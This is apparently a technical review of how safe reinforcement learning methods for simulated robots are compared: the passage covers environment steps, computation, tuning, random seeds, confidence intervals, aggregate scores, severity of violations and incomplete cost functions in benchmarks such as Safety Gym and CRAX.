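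The recordings came from the actual game, however. Kazantzidis and colleagues played 600 episodes of the basic version and 800 of a harder one with potholes and other cars. They mostly drove safely but sometimes took unsafe actions on purpose, to stand in for past failures or controlled accidents. At 1,000 steps per episode, the 600 episodes contain up to 600,000 steps. If 1% of those were on grass, the true count for DROPJ would be 6,000 unsafe steps, which is more than zero but still far fewer than 50,000.

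Excluding the accidents in the recordings from the violation count makes sense if the recordings already exist, because training on them causes no new accidents. But a fair comparison would give the same recordings to the model-free agent, which could also learn from them. DRQV2 is also a weak safety baseline because it had no cost limit and was trained only to maximise reward.

DROPJ may need much less data than it used. With a world model trained on 25 recordings, its return and time on the grass worsened only slightly, though with ten it could barely drive. This test used the basic game, and Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the harder version usually needed more data.

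Simulators can supply uncounted experience too. Huang and colleagues gave one planner access to the real simulator. For each real action, it tries 150 sequences of 15 actions in each of six rounds, or 13,500 simulated actions. That is reasonable for testing how well planning works with perfect predictions, but such an agent should not be included in a comparison of sample efficiency.

Tuning also uses data. For each task in their main tuning experiments, Tomilin and colleagues ran 11 configurations of PPO-Lagrangian with three seeds each, at 300 million steps per run, for a total of 9.9 billion steps. A robot tuned in the real world would commit violations in all of those runs, including the ones researchers discard.

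### 4. Computation

Agents with equal numbers of environment steps can differ enormously in how much they compute. The settings that As and colleagues list confirm their figure of 12 million imagined steps per episode for LAMBDA:

100 updates × 32 sequences × 50 starting states × 15 imagined steps × 5 models = 12,000,000

In a run of 1 million environment steps, or 1,000 episodes, LAMBDA makes 100,000 gradient updates and learns from 12 billion imagined steps, which is 12,000 for each real one. An on-policy agent that collects 30,000 steps per batch updates its policy only about 33 times over the same number of environment steps.

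The table compares several methods. A decision is one choice of action, however many environment steps that action lasts.

| Method | Average uses of each stored decision in training | Imagined steps in training, per decision | Predictions to choose one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian in CRAX | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| LAMBDA | 320 | 24,000 | 0 |
| SafeDreamer, planning versions | 512 | about 7,700 | about 45,000 |
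| MPC-RCE | 70 passes each time the model retrains | 0 | up to 128,000 |

Tomilin and colleagues point out that giving two methods the same number of steps doesn't equalise the amount of learning, so they report how often SAC-Lagrangian reuses its data. A good control for LAMBDA would be an off-policy agent that reuses its data as heavily as LAMBDA does. That agent might need other changes to work, because value functions can become unstable when they train too often on the same data.

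Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the application. LAMBDA takes about 18 hours to train for 1 million steps on a single graphics card, mostly because each gradient update takes half a second. In simulation, a model-free agent may get through many more steps in that time. Tomilin and colleagues measured peak speeds of 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second for Safety-Gymnasium. At those speeds, simulating 10 million steps takes an hour or less, though learning takes additional time. With a physical robot that might hurt someone, 18 hours of computing is worth it if it prevents even a few accidents.

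Planning time matters because a real robot, unlike a simulated one, keeps moving while the planner runs. An environment step of the Point robot represents 0.02 seconds, so MPC-RCE would have to make up to 128,000 predictions in that time to control a real robot at the same rate.

Limits on computation can also weaken a baseline. Because simulation was slow, Huang and colleagues limited the planner that used the real simulator to 150 candidate sequences, while SafeDreamer's planner had 500. The smaller search may partly explain why the simulator-based planner performed poorly on PointButton1.

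### 5. Code and tuning

A published score depends on the implementation and its settings. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on the easiest Point Push task from 25.3 to 81.2 by changing one general PPO setting. The cost barely changed, from 24.6 to 24.9.

The setting was the clip, ε, which limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one:

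ratio = π_new(action) / π_old(action)

Once the ratio for a good action exceeds 1 + ε, making that action still more likely no longer increases the objective. With ε at 0.3, an action can become up to 30% more likely before reaching this limit. With ε at 0.1, the limit is 10%, so the policy changes less at each update. This setting is not specific to safety, and researchers who tuned only the Lagrangian part would have missed its effect. Changing the step size for the penalty weight λ moved the return only between 23.7 and 39.4.

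The new clip setting reversed the ranking of PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. In the same experiments, FOCOPS earned 50.3 with its standard settings, twice as much as PPO-Lagrangian with the old clip but much less than PPO-Lagrangian with the new one. FOCOPS has no clip, but tuning also improved it, to 71.2, when the researchers lowered the weight on staying close to the old policy. PPO-Lagrangian's 81.2 is still higher, even though FOCOPS had 500 million steps for this result and PPO-Lagrangian had 300 million. CRAX's overall tally of wins used the old clip, so PPO-Lagrangian's low position there partly reflects an unfavourable setting.

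The effect was much smaller on Point Goal, where the same change raised PPO-Lagrangian's return only from 33.9 to 37.2. The starting value of 0.3 came from settings that other researchers had tuned for unconstrained walking and running. A value of 0.2, which is common in other PPO code, already gave 74.7 on Point Push. So published baselines on Safety Gym are not necessarily this badly tuned. Still, a threefold change in return is about as large as SPOWL's smallest lead over PPO-Lagrangian on the Point and Car tasks with a cost limit of 2. A lead of that size is weak evidence for the value of a model unless the baseline was comparably tuned.

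Settings can also become unsuitable when researchers reuse a method under new conditions. Huang and colleagues reran MBPPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2 instead of the 18 its designers used, but kept the factor of 0.02 that scales the limit down for short imagined trajectories. This allowed the agent only 0.04 unsafe steps per trajectory. If trajectories were still a tenth as long as an episode, this limit equals 0.4 unsafe steps per episode, a fifth of the nominal limit. This may be one reason the agent's return stopped rising once its cost was low.

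They also enlarged the model-free baselines' networks from two layers of 64 units to four layers of 512, to make the comparison with model-based methods fairer. This removes one difference, but a larger network often needs different settings, such as a new learning rate. The best safeguard is to give every method the same number of tuning trials and report them all. Keeping a baseline's original settings is fair only if the task, the cost limit and the length of training stay the same.

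#### The same method in two code bases

One implementation of an algorithm may learn much faster than another of the same algorithm, even without deliberate tuning. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant Velocity task in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, where they used OmniSafe's code. They matched the robot, the speed limit of 2.62 metres per second, the cost limit of 25 and the episode length of 1,000 steps. They ran each version with ten seeds for 2 million steps. Both reached a return of nearly 3,000 with costs around the limit, but CRAX levelled off after about 1.0 million steps and OmniSafe after about 1.9 million.

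Tomilin and colleagues list several remaining differences:

- The two versions of the physics simulator calculate contacts differently, which matters for a robot whose feet keep hitting the ground.
- The two PPO implementations have different network sizes and optimiser settings.
- CRAX squeezes every action smoothly into the permitted range, while OmniSafe samples actions that may fall outside it, and the simulator cuts them off at the motor.

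The third difference affects the reward, because the task penalises actions in proportion to their square. Suppose the policy proposes an action of 1.8 when the maximum is 1. In OmniSafe, the penalty is based on 1.8² = 3.24, although the motor only applies 1. CRAX first squeezes the action to about 0.95, so the penalty is based on 0.95² ≈ 0.90. This explains why returns started near −175 in OmniSafe and near −10 in CRAX, but the gap closed once the policies moved away from their initial actions. The experiment changed all the listed differences at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed to the faster learning.

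Tomilin and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a step in CRAX equals a step in Safety-Gymnasium, and they present the experiment as a sanity check. Still, if the same algorithm's results can differ by a factor of 1.9 between code bases on nearly the same task, a twofold gain in sample efficiency could come entirely from the implementation. The threefold to fourfold gain reported for MBPPO-Lagrangian is larger, but not large enough to ignore differences in the code.

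### An audit of LAMBDA against TRPO-Lagrangian

The comparison by As and colleagues is good to audit because they report most of the relevant conditions. The last column shows which method each difference probably helps.

| Condition | LAMBDA | TRPO-Lagrangian | Probably helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and cost limit | SG6, limit 25 | The same | Neither |
| Observations | Images from a front camera | Pseudo-lidar, which detects objects behind others | TRPO-Lagrangian |
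| Steps, score table | 1 million or 2 million | The same, with a method designed for longer runs | LAMBDA |
| Steps, learning curves | 1 million or 2 million | 10 million, or 100 million for Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Repeated actions | Two steps per decision | No repeat listed | Unclear |
| Data before training | Random policy or existing dataset, amount not given | None needed | LAMBDA, slightly |
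| Use of old data | Stores and reuses it | Discards each batch | LAMBDA |
| Computation per million steps | 100,000 gradient updates and 12 billion imagined steps | About 33 policy updates | LAMBDA |
| Knowledge of the cost | Cost model built for a 0-or-1 signal, with extra weight on unsafe examples | No cost model | LAMBDA, slightly |
| Code and tuning | The authors' own code, with shared settings for all tasks | Settings from the 2019 benchmark | LAMBDA |

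LAMBDA's higher return after equal training is credible on most tasks, especially since it had the less informative sensor. The evidence that its model caused the advantage is weaker, because LAMBDA also kept its old data and used far more computation. There is no sign that it trained more safely overall when compared at the same number of steps.

The most useful addition would be a SAC-Lagrangian agent with a replay buffer, the same camera images as LAMBDA and the same number of gradient updates. Comparing the two agents after the same number of steps, and again when each first reaches a preset return within the cost limit, would show how much LAMBDA's imagined experience contributed to its learning speed and safety.

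## Deciding whether a difference exceeds chance

Even under equal conditions, one method may beat another by luck. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) demonstrates this with ten TRPO agents that learned to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using the same settings and differing only in their random seeds. The researchers averaged the agents in two groups of five, and a standard test on the two learning curves gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence that one algorithm was better. Neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence for a difference. Still, anyone who saw only the two averages would have concluded that the groups used different methods and that one was better.

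### Why runs differ, and why costs are especially noisy

The seed determines the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions, the layouts it encounters and the stored data it trains on. Even runs with the same seed may differ, because graphics processors can introduce their own randomness, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Small differences then grow because each agent learns from data its own behaviour produced.

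Costs are often noisier than rewards because unsafe steps cluster, as in the long violations that Eckel and colleagues measure. Suppose an agent averages 25 unsafe steps in episodes of 1,000. If each step were unsafe independently of the others, the standard deviation of episodic cost would be about 5. If the agent instead crossed hazards at random times and each crossing took 12 steps, it would be about 17. The average of ten test episodes would then typically be off by 5 or 6 unsafe steps, enough to misjudge whether a policy meets the cost limit.

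More test episodes reduce this error, but they don't replace seeds. A thousand episodes can measure one policy precisely without showing what the next training run would produce.

A single failed run can also dominate the mean. If four seeds end with a cost of 5 and the fifth with 180, the average is 40, over the limit of 25, although four of the five policies are safe. Conversely, if four seeds end at 30 and the fifth learns to stand still at a cost of 0, the average is 24, and a method that usually breaks the limit appears to meet it.

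Ray and colleagues avoid the second problem by calculating each run's excess cost before averaging, so a run in which the robot stays still can't offset runs that exceed the limit. But this biases the average upward. If a method's runs have costs centered on the limit of 25 with a standard deviation of 5, the average excess is about 2 rather than 0, because runs below the limit count as zero.

### The 20-seed study

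Tomilin and colleagues measured how much the random seed affects results in safe reinforcement learning. They trained their eight baselines on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks, with 20 seeds for each pairing of baseline and task and 500 million steps per run. The 1,280 runs total 640 billion steps, which would take about a year to simulate in Safety-Gymnasium even at its peak speed.

For each method and task, they calculated a 95% confidence interval around the average final score. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average. They divided half the interval's width by the average score, so that tasks with different scales could be compared, and then averaged over the eight baselines and over both reward and cost:

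| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, the intervals around the learning curves overlapped for most of training, so the order of the methods was unclear. The intervals narrowed slowly beyond five seeds, and Tomilin and colleagues chose ten for their main results.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With two seeds, the half-width was 382% on Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. The main text also reports about 30% for the hardest tasks, but with 20 seeds. Doubling the number of seeds would normally shrink an interval by about 30%, so if both figures are right, the extra runs must have varied more than the first ten.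 Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy.

On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the later ones did not. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

The study tested no model-based methods, so its figures are only a rough guide to them. Its agents had also finished most of their learning after 500 million steps. Model-based runs often stop after 1 million or fewer, when some agents may have learned the task and others not. Because the study combines reward and cost, it doesn't show which varies more. Final costs may look unusually stable in CRAX because most of its constrained methods steer towards a cost of 25. When an agent's average cost is near zero, one or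 two accidents can make its interval very wide in percentage terms.

Atari games provide some evidence about short runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps per game. They found that comparing median scores reliably on this benchmark takes roughly 50 to 100 runs.

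Most safety studies use few seeds. Ray et al., Liu et al. and Hogewind et al. used three, the LAMBDA, SMBPO and SafeDreamer studies used five, and the MBPPO-Lagrangian study used eight. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), five runs are too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few when the results are heavily skewed.

### A worked example

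The usual interval for the mean of n runs is:

mean ± t · s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation between runs. The multiplier t accounts for s being an estimate, and is larger when there are fewer runs, at 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. For two methods with n seeds each and similar spreads, the half-width for the difference is t · s · √(2/n), where t is somewhat smaller because s is estimated from both sets of runs.

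Suppose the baseline averages 100 unsafe steps and each method's runs have a standard deviation of 20. That spread is realistic, since CRAX's averages at three and five seeds imply a standard deviation of 16% to 18% if the intervals come from this formula.

| Seeds per method | Half-width for one mean | Half-width for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 45 |
| 5 | 25 | 29 |
| 10 | 14 | 19 |
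| 20 | 9 | 13 |

If a model-based agent averages 70 unsafe steps and a model-free agent averages 100, the difference is 30. With three seeds, the interval for the difference is 30 ± 45, so the model-based agent could actually be worse. With five seeds it is 30 ± 29, which barely excludes zero, and with ten it is 30 ± 19. The interval for the difference is the right one to check, because the two methods' separate intervals can overlap even when it excludes zero, as they do here with five seeds.

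An experimenter planning a study should allow for bad luck as well. If the true gap is 30, a study with five seeds will miss it about half the time. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds to control both false alarms and missed differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

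seeds per method ≈ 15.7 · (s / gap)²

With s = 20 and a gap of 30, the rule gives seven seeds, and the correction for small samples raises this to eight or nine. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, points out that halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds, because the rule squares the gap. A gap of 15 would require about 28.

Three seeds are enough, however, to detect a hundredfold gap, such as a baseline that averages 100 unsafe steps and a model-based agent that averages one, even when runs vary far more than 20%. If a typical run differs from its method's average by a factor of three, the same calculation on logarithms gives a 95% interval of roughly 8-fold to 1,200-fold. The exact ratio is very uncertain, but there is little doubt that the model-based agent is safer.

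This conclusion depends on the formula's assumption that runs follow a bell curve. A permutation test avoids that assumption by measuring how often shuffling the runs between methods produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses this test to compare algorithms. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and the gap is largest in the two that put the three lowest costs in the same group. Three seeds per method therefore can't give a p-value below 0.10, however large the gap. With five seeds per method, the minimum is 0.008.

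### Which published gaps are large enough

The next table applies the same 20% variation to results from earlier sections. It lists each gap and its half-width as percentages of the baseline's average. A gap smaller than its half-width could be due to chance.

| Comparison | Seeds | Gap | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer and LAMBDA, final cost | 5 each | 94% lower | 29% |
| MPC-RCE and MPC-CEM, violations on PointGoal1 | 3 each | 91% lower | 45% |
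| Constrained MBPO and CPO, total cost on AntSafe | 4 and 2 | 97% lower | 48% |
| Constrained MBPO and CPO, total cost on HalfCheetahSafe | 4 and 2 | 42% lower | 48% |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, violations up to convergence | 8 each | about 60% lower | 21% |
| LAMBDA and TRPO-Lagrangian, violations in the first million steps of PointGoal1 | 5 for LAMBDA | 17% higher | 29% if both had 5 |

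The very large reductions in violations exceed chance. The evidence is too weak to show that constrained MBPO beats CPO on HalfCheetahSafe, or that LAMBDA is more dangerous than TRPO-Lagrangian over the same amount of training. On the Point and Car tasks, SPOWL had 16% to 47% fewer unsafe steps than PPO-Lagrangian with a strict limit. Confirming a 47% reduction would take four or five seeds per method, and confirming a 16% reduction would take about 25.

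MPC-RCE averaged 16 unsafe steps on PointGoal1, or 48 in total over three seeds. If each hazard crossing took 12 steps, that is only four crossings. Eight crossings would have doubled its average to 32, still far below MPC-CEM's 184. MPC-RCE is therefore very probably safer on this task, but the elevenfold ratio is imprecise because it depends on so few crossings.

A standard deviation of 20% is also optimistic for methods that sometimes fail outright. In Liu, Zhang and Cong's experiments, the standard deviation of SAC-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal1 was half the mean, which gives an interval of 20.6 ± 12.8 at five seeds.

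Testing on many tasks also makes false alarms more likely. If two methods are equally good, a comparison at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding a difference. Over all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so it requires more seeds to detect the same difference.

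### Better summaries, and what they hide

Agarwal and colleagues propose several tools for studies with only 3 to 10 runs per task. They designed these tools to evaluate reward, and some of them can hide the failures that matter for safety.

The **stratified bootstrap** estimates uncertainty by reusing a study's runs. For each task, a program randomly draws as many runs as the study has for that task, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the overall score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

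Agarwal and colleagues checked these intervals against 200 runs of one Atari algorithm and found them too narrow with three runs per game but good with about ten or more. *Position* (2024) puts the minimum at 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. The two papers tested different ways of combining scores, which may explain the disagreement, but both minimums exceed the three to five seeds common in safety studies.

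A bootstrap can't include a kind of failure that never occurred in the original runs. If a method produces an unsafe policy in 20% of training runs, there is a 33% chance that five seeds will include no unsafe run. Every resample will then contain only safe runs, and the interval will make the method look reliably safe.

The **interquartile mean** pools the runs from all tasks, discards the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, detecting improvements took far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

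For safety, however, the outliers may be the most important runs. Suppose a study has five tasks with five seeds each. On four tasks every run ends with a cost of 2, and on the fifth every run ends with a cost of 150. The mean is 31.6, which exceeds the limit of 25. The interquartile mean is 2, because it drops the six highest costs, including all five from the failed task. The stratified bootstrap doesn't reveal the failure either. Each resample contains exactly five runs from the failed task, and the trimming removes them all, so the 95% interval is 2 to 2.

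Huang and colleagues use this layout of five tasks and five runs for SafeDreamer's image experiments. They report the mean and median alongside the interquartile mean, and show learning curves for each task, so readers can check for such a failure.

A **performance profile** plots the share of runs that score above each possible value. For costs, the height of the curve at the limit of 25 is the share of runs over the limit, and the right-hand end shows the worst run. This makes it the most useful of these tools for safety, but it doesn't identify which tasks the bad runs came from, and separate profiles for return and cost don't show whether the same runs did well on both. If 60% of runs earn a good return and 60% meet the limit, the share that does both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A single profile shows this share if the return is first set to 0 for any run over the limit.

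Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the **probability of improvement**, the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same task. This measure ignores the size of the difference. If a method takes one fewer unsafe step than its rival in nine of ten comparisons and 500 more in the tenth, it still scores 90%.

### The worst seed and the share within the limit

Confidence intervals describe the average over many training runs, but someone training a single robot gets only one run. With 20 seeds and a standard deviation of 20%, the average is known to within 9%, but the next run could differ from it by about 40%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends plotting individual runs and using tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains a given share of all runs.

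Chan and colleagues measure risk more directly by averaging only the worst runs. They note that the interquartile range, a common measure of spread, "cuts off the tails". With five seeds, the worst 20% is a single run, so it is simplest to report that run's cost and return. The experimenter should also report the run with the lowest return, because the robot in that run may have met the cost limit by standing still.

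The worst of ten runs tends to be worse than the worst of three, so comparing two methods by their worst runs requires the same number of seeds for each. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, three seeds have a 27% chance of including a failure, and 20 seeds have an 88% chance.

The share of seeds that stay within the limit is easier to compare, and its interval is simple to calculate. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, to estimate how likely a new seed is to succeed. When all 50 seeds succeed, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. If all n seeds succeed, the lower end is n / (n + 3.84).

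| Seeds within the limit | 95% interval for the chance that a new seed is within it |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |

A method that fails four times in ten could still succeed on all five seeds. The success rate needs the same small tolerance above the limit as steps to feasibility.

Publishing the return, final cost and total training cost of every run takes little space and lets readers calculate any of these summaries themselves. Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish all their runs for this reason.

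### Averages over tasks

An average over tasks can hide a robot that a method can't control at all. Ray and colleagues' normalised scores for the 18 Safety Gym environments, where unconstrained PPO scores 1, show this when split by robot:

| Score | All 18 | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, return | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| TRPO, return | 1.09 | 1.44 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
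| CPO, violation | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.07 |

PPO-Lagrangian works moderately well on two robots and not at all on the third, but its average of 0.24 suggests an agent that works slowly on all three. TRPO appears slightly better than PPO overall, but it earned 31% less on Doggo. CPO removes about 40% of PPO's excess cost on average, but none on Doggo.

The choice of tasks changes how much such a failure affects the average. Doggo accounts for a third of the full set but only one of the six environments in SG6, so a method that fails on Doggo will look better on SG6. This partly explains why PPO-Lagrangian's average return rises to 0.38 on SG6.

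Dividing by PPO's score can also give one task too much influence. Agarwal and colleagues found that the average of PPO-normalised scores on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, depended heavily on a few games. They recommend scaling each score between estimated minimum and maximum values instead. LAMBDA's average return on SG6 also depends heavily on one task, DoggoGoal1, where its score is inflated.

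Running more seeds makes the average more precise, but an average of 0.24 still hides a zero on one task. Chan and colleagues recommend inspecting each environment separately as well as in aggregate. For safety, a table with one row per task should come first, and any claim that a method meets the cost limit should depend on its worst task.

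## What the benchmarks do not capture

A robot in Safety Gym can spend a whole episode inside a hazard without being damaged, and it starts the next episode from a new, safe position. A physical robot can be damaged and is not automatically returned to safety. These differences matter to the comparison if they would favor either model-based or model-free methods.

### Severity

By default, PointGoal2 counts each unsafe step as one violation, whether the agent brushes against a vase, enters a hazard, or does both at once.

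A low violation count means low harm only if the violations are about equally serious. On PointButton1, suppose a gremlin stands for a person, and hitting it does 50 times as much harm as pressing a wrong button. One agent presses wrong buttons on 198 steps and hits gremlins on 2. Another presses wrong buttons on 90 steps and hits gremlins on 10. The second agent has half as many unsafe steps (100 against 200) but does about twice as much harm (590 against 298). Model-based and model-free agents both train on a cost that is the same for every unsafe step, so training does not favor the less harmful pattern.

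Some of the published gaps are so large that differences in the severity of violations would not easily reverse them. On AntSafe, constrained MBPO reached the required return at 1/29 of CPO's total cost, so its average violation would have to be 29 times as harmful as CPO's to cancel that lead. Smaller gaps are easier to reverse. On the Point and Car tasks, SPOWL's largest lead over a strict PPO-Lagrangian agent was 47% fewer unsafe steps. That lead would disappear if SPOWL's violations were on average 1.9 times as harmful as the PPO-Lagrangian agent's.

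Ray and colleagues explain that Safety Gym returns a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element as well as a combined cost, so a study can report violation counts by kind or weight them by severity without changing the simulation.

Safety Gym also lets the robot carry on after an accident. In *Recovery RL*, by contrast, an episode ends at the first violation. The agent estimates its risk with this formula:

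Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The factor (1 − c) stops the sum at the first violation, so with γ = 1, Q is the probability that a violation occurs.

Ending episodes this way in Safety Gym would probably hurt Lagrangian agents more than planners. If a hazard crossing takes 12 steps, an agent at the cost limit of 25 makes about two crossings per episode. If the crossings come at random times, about 88% of its episodes would end early, and the agent would lose the rest of the data from each. MPC-RCE's 16 unsafe steps in ten episodes of PointGoal1 amount to one or two crossings. However, ending an episode early also removes future reward, so even an agent that ignores cost would have an incentive to avoid hazards. Model-free agents might therefore become safer.

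### Irreversible harm

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode is reasonable when the damage is repairable. Wagner and colleagues accept limits above zero for "soft" constraints, such as limiting wear and tear or finishing a robot's mission before its battery runs out. They argue that such limits are wrong where any violation is a catastrophe, because even one is unacceptable.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for tolerating some violations. Some damage is undesirable but not deadly, as when their tomato-picking robot ruins fruit. A robot can also learn about danger from historical accident data or in a simulator, and start real work only after training. They concede in their appendix that it would be unrealistic to have a real robot violate the constraints repeatedly just to collect the unsafe data their method needs.

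The second defence weakens the case for model-based methods. If all training happens in a simulator, violations hurt nobody and extra steps only use computing time, so a model-free agent that needs 3 million steps is acceptable. Reducing training violations matters most when damage is minor enough to let a robot learn on the job but still worth avoiding, as with the tomato robot. It also matters when no simulator is accurate enough to train in.

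Neither model-based nor model-free methods offer a reliable way to learn from scratch when a single accident is unacceptable. On PointGoal2, Wagner and colleagues' trained SB-TRPO policy completed 68% of episodes without a violation. If episodes are independent, it would complete ten in a row without a violation only 2% of the time. C-TRPO completed 88% of episodes without a violation, which gives 28% for ten in a row, but its return was negative. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards when deploying their method.

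Model-based agents can come closer to zero violations during training, but they don't reliably reach it. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the method behind OmniSafe's CAPPETS. Its agent broke a speed limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 training episodes with the HalfCheetah robot, while the model-free baselines broke it far more often. On a car-racing task with camera images and a cost limit of zero, the method reduced violations substantially but could not avoid them. According to the paper, exploration always breaks a zero limit at first.

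*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the problem as a paradox, since an agent must learn to be safe without enough data on the dangerous region or a prior model of it. The paper proposes a model-free agent that learns a "safety index", a function that rates how dangerous a state is, much as other agents learn value functions. The goal is a policy with no violations that doesn't require the agent to keep visiting dangerous states. Like a model-based agent, this agent still needs some initial information about danger.

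One alternative is to define safety as reversibility, so that an agent is safe if it never enters a state it cannot leave. Ray and colleagues reject this as a general definition because it also rules out good irreversible actions, such as a surgical incision that a patient needs.

### Costs that the designer leaves out

In the simulator, the agent receives a signal for every violation at the step where it happens. In a real building, a robot might scratch a floor without any sensor detecting it, or damage something its designer had not thought to list as a hazard.

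The cost function in PointGoal1 is incomplete in a small way, because it does not count collisions with the vase. The same is true of the pillar in PointPush1. An agent could hit the vase or the pillar in every episode and still get a perfect safety score on these tasks.

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that designers who get reward functions wrong will also get cost functions wrong, so constraints only move the specification problem from rewards to costs. Ray and colleagues reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a rule against striking people still applies when a robot switches to assembling a different product, even though the reward for assembling the first product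 may no longer be useful.

This is a good argument for keeping costs separate from rewards, but any particular cost function may still be incomplete. The standard tasks also can't show whether the conjecture is true, because the simulator supplies the costs. Ray and colleagues suggest using Safety Gym to study agents that have to infer the safety requirements from human data.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-Gymnasium doesn't fully cover human-centred constraints, such as those needed when people and robots work together. Its costs are mostly geometric or mechanical. In one robotic-hand task, a forefinger joint can turn 20 degrees either way, and any angle beyond 10 degrees incurs a cost of 1. It would be much harder to write a formula for how closely a robot may pass someone without alarming them.

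A faulty cost function could affect model-based and model-free agents differently. A planner that compares hundreds of action sequences may quickly exploit a gap in the cost function, as it does with errors in its dynamics model. But a model-based agent may have less to relearn once someone corrects the function. MPC-RCE keeps its cost classifier separate from its dynamics model, so an engineer could relabel the stored data and retrain only the classifier. A model-free agent would also have to relearn its policy, although an off-policy agent could use the relabelled data for this.

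This advantage depends on the model having kept the relevant information. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact the agent needs to choose a safe action. SPOWL's world model doesn't reconstruct its observations, so it might leave vases out of its latent state if they had never affected reward or cost. Relabelling alone would not restore that information.

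Ray and colleagues propose a transfer test that would show how much model-based and model-free agents each have to relearn. An agent trains on a level 1 task and then moves to level 2, which has the same task but different safety requirements, and the experimenter measures how quickly it adapts. In the Goal tasks, for instance, the safety requirements cover vases only at level 2.

### Prior knowledge

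Agents in these benchmarks usually start with no knowledge of the task or its dangers, whereas real projects often have recorded data, a simulator or a controller that works, though not very well.

Thomas and colleagues argue that model-based methods have an advantage because they can use prior knowledge. Engineers often know which states are dangerous, such as a car on the wrong side of the road, and a model can predict whether an action leads to one. In their view, model-free algorithms typically can't use this knowledge and must commit some violations before learning to avoid them.

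*Recovery RL* is a counterexample, because it gives a model-free agent prior knowledge in the form of data. Before the agent learns the task, the method trains its risk estimate on recorded violations, which can come from supervised demonstrations or from accidents during other tasks. As in RECREG, a separate recovery policy takes over when the task policy proposes an action that looks too risky. But the risk estimate doesn't need a world model, and the task policy can be model-free.

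A fair comparison would give both families the same prior knowledge. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (2019) comes close to this in its comparison of learning speed. On a navigation task, the model-based SAVED and a model-free baseline, OEFD, both started with demonstrations, but OEFD took much longer to start succeeding. Demonstrations with almost 50% higher cost barely changed OEFD's learning curve, so their quality probably doesn't explain the delay. The size of the collision penalty mattered more. With a large penalty, the model-free agents learned to avoid the obstacle, but their learning was slower. With a small one, they took more risks and succeeded more often.

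#### How SOOPER uses a safe policy

Prior knowledge can also take the form of a policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present SOOPER, a model-based method that starts with a safe but mediocre policy, called the prior. Before each real action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come:

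total = cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a)

Q is the estimated cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior for the rest of the episode. It includes a penalty for disagreement between the networks in the dynamics ensemble. If Q is below the limit d, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise it takes the prior's action.

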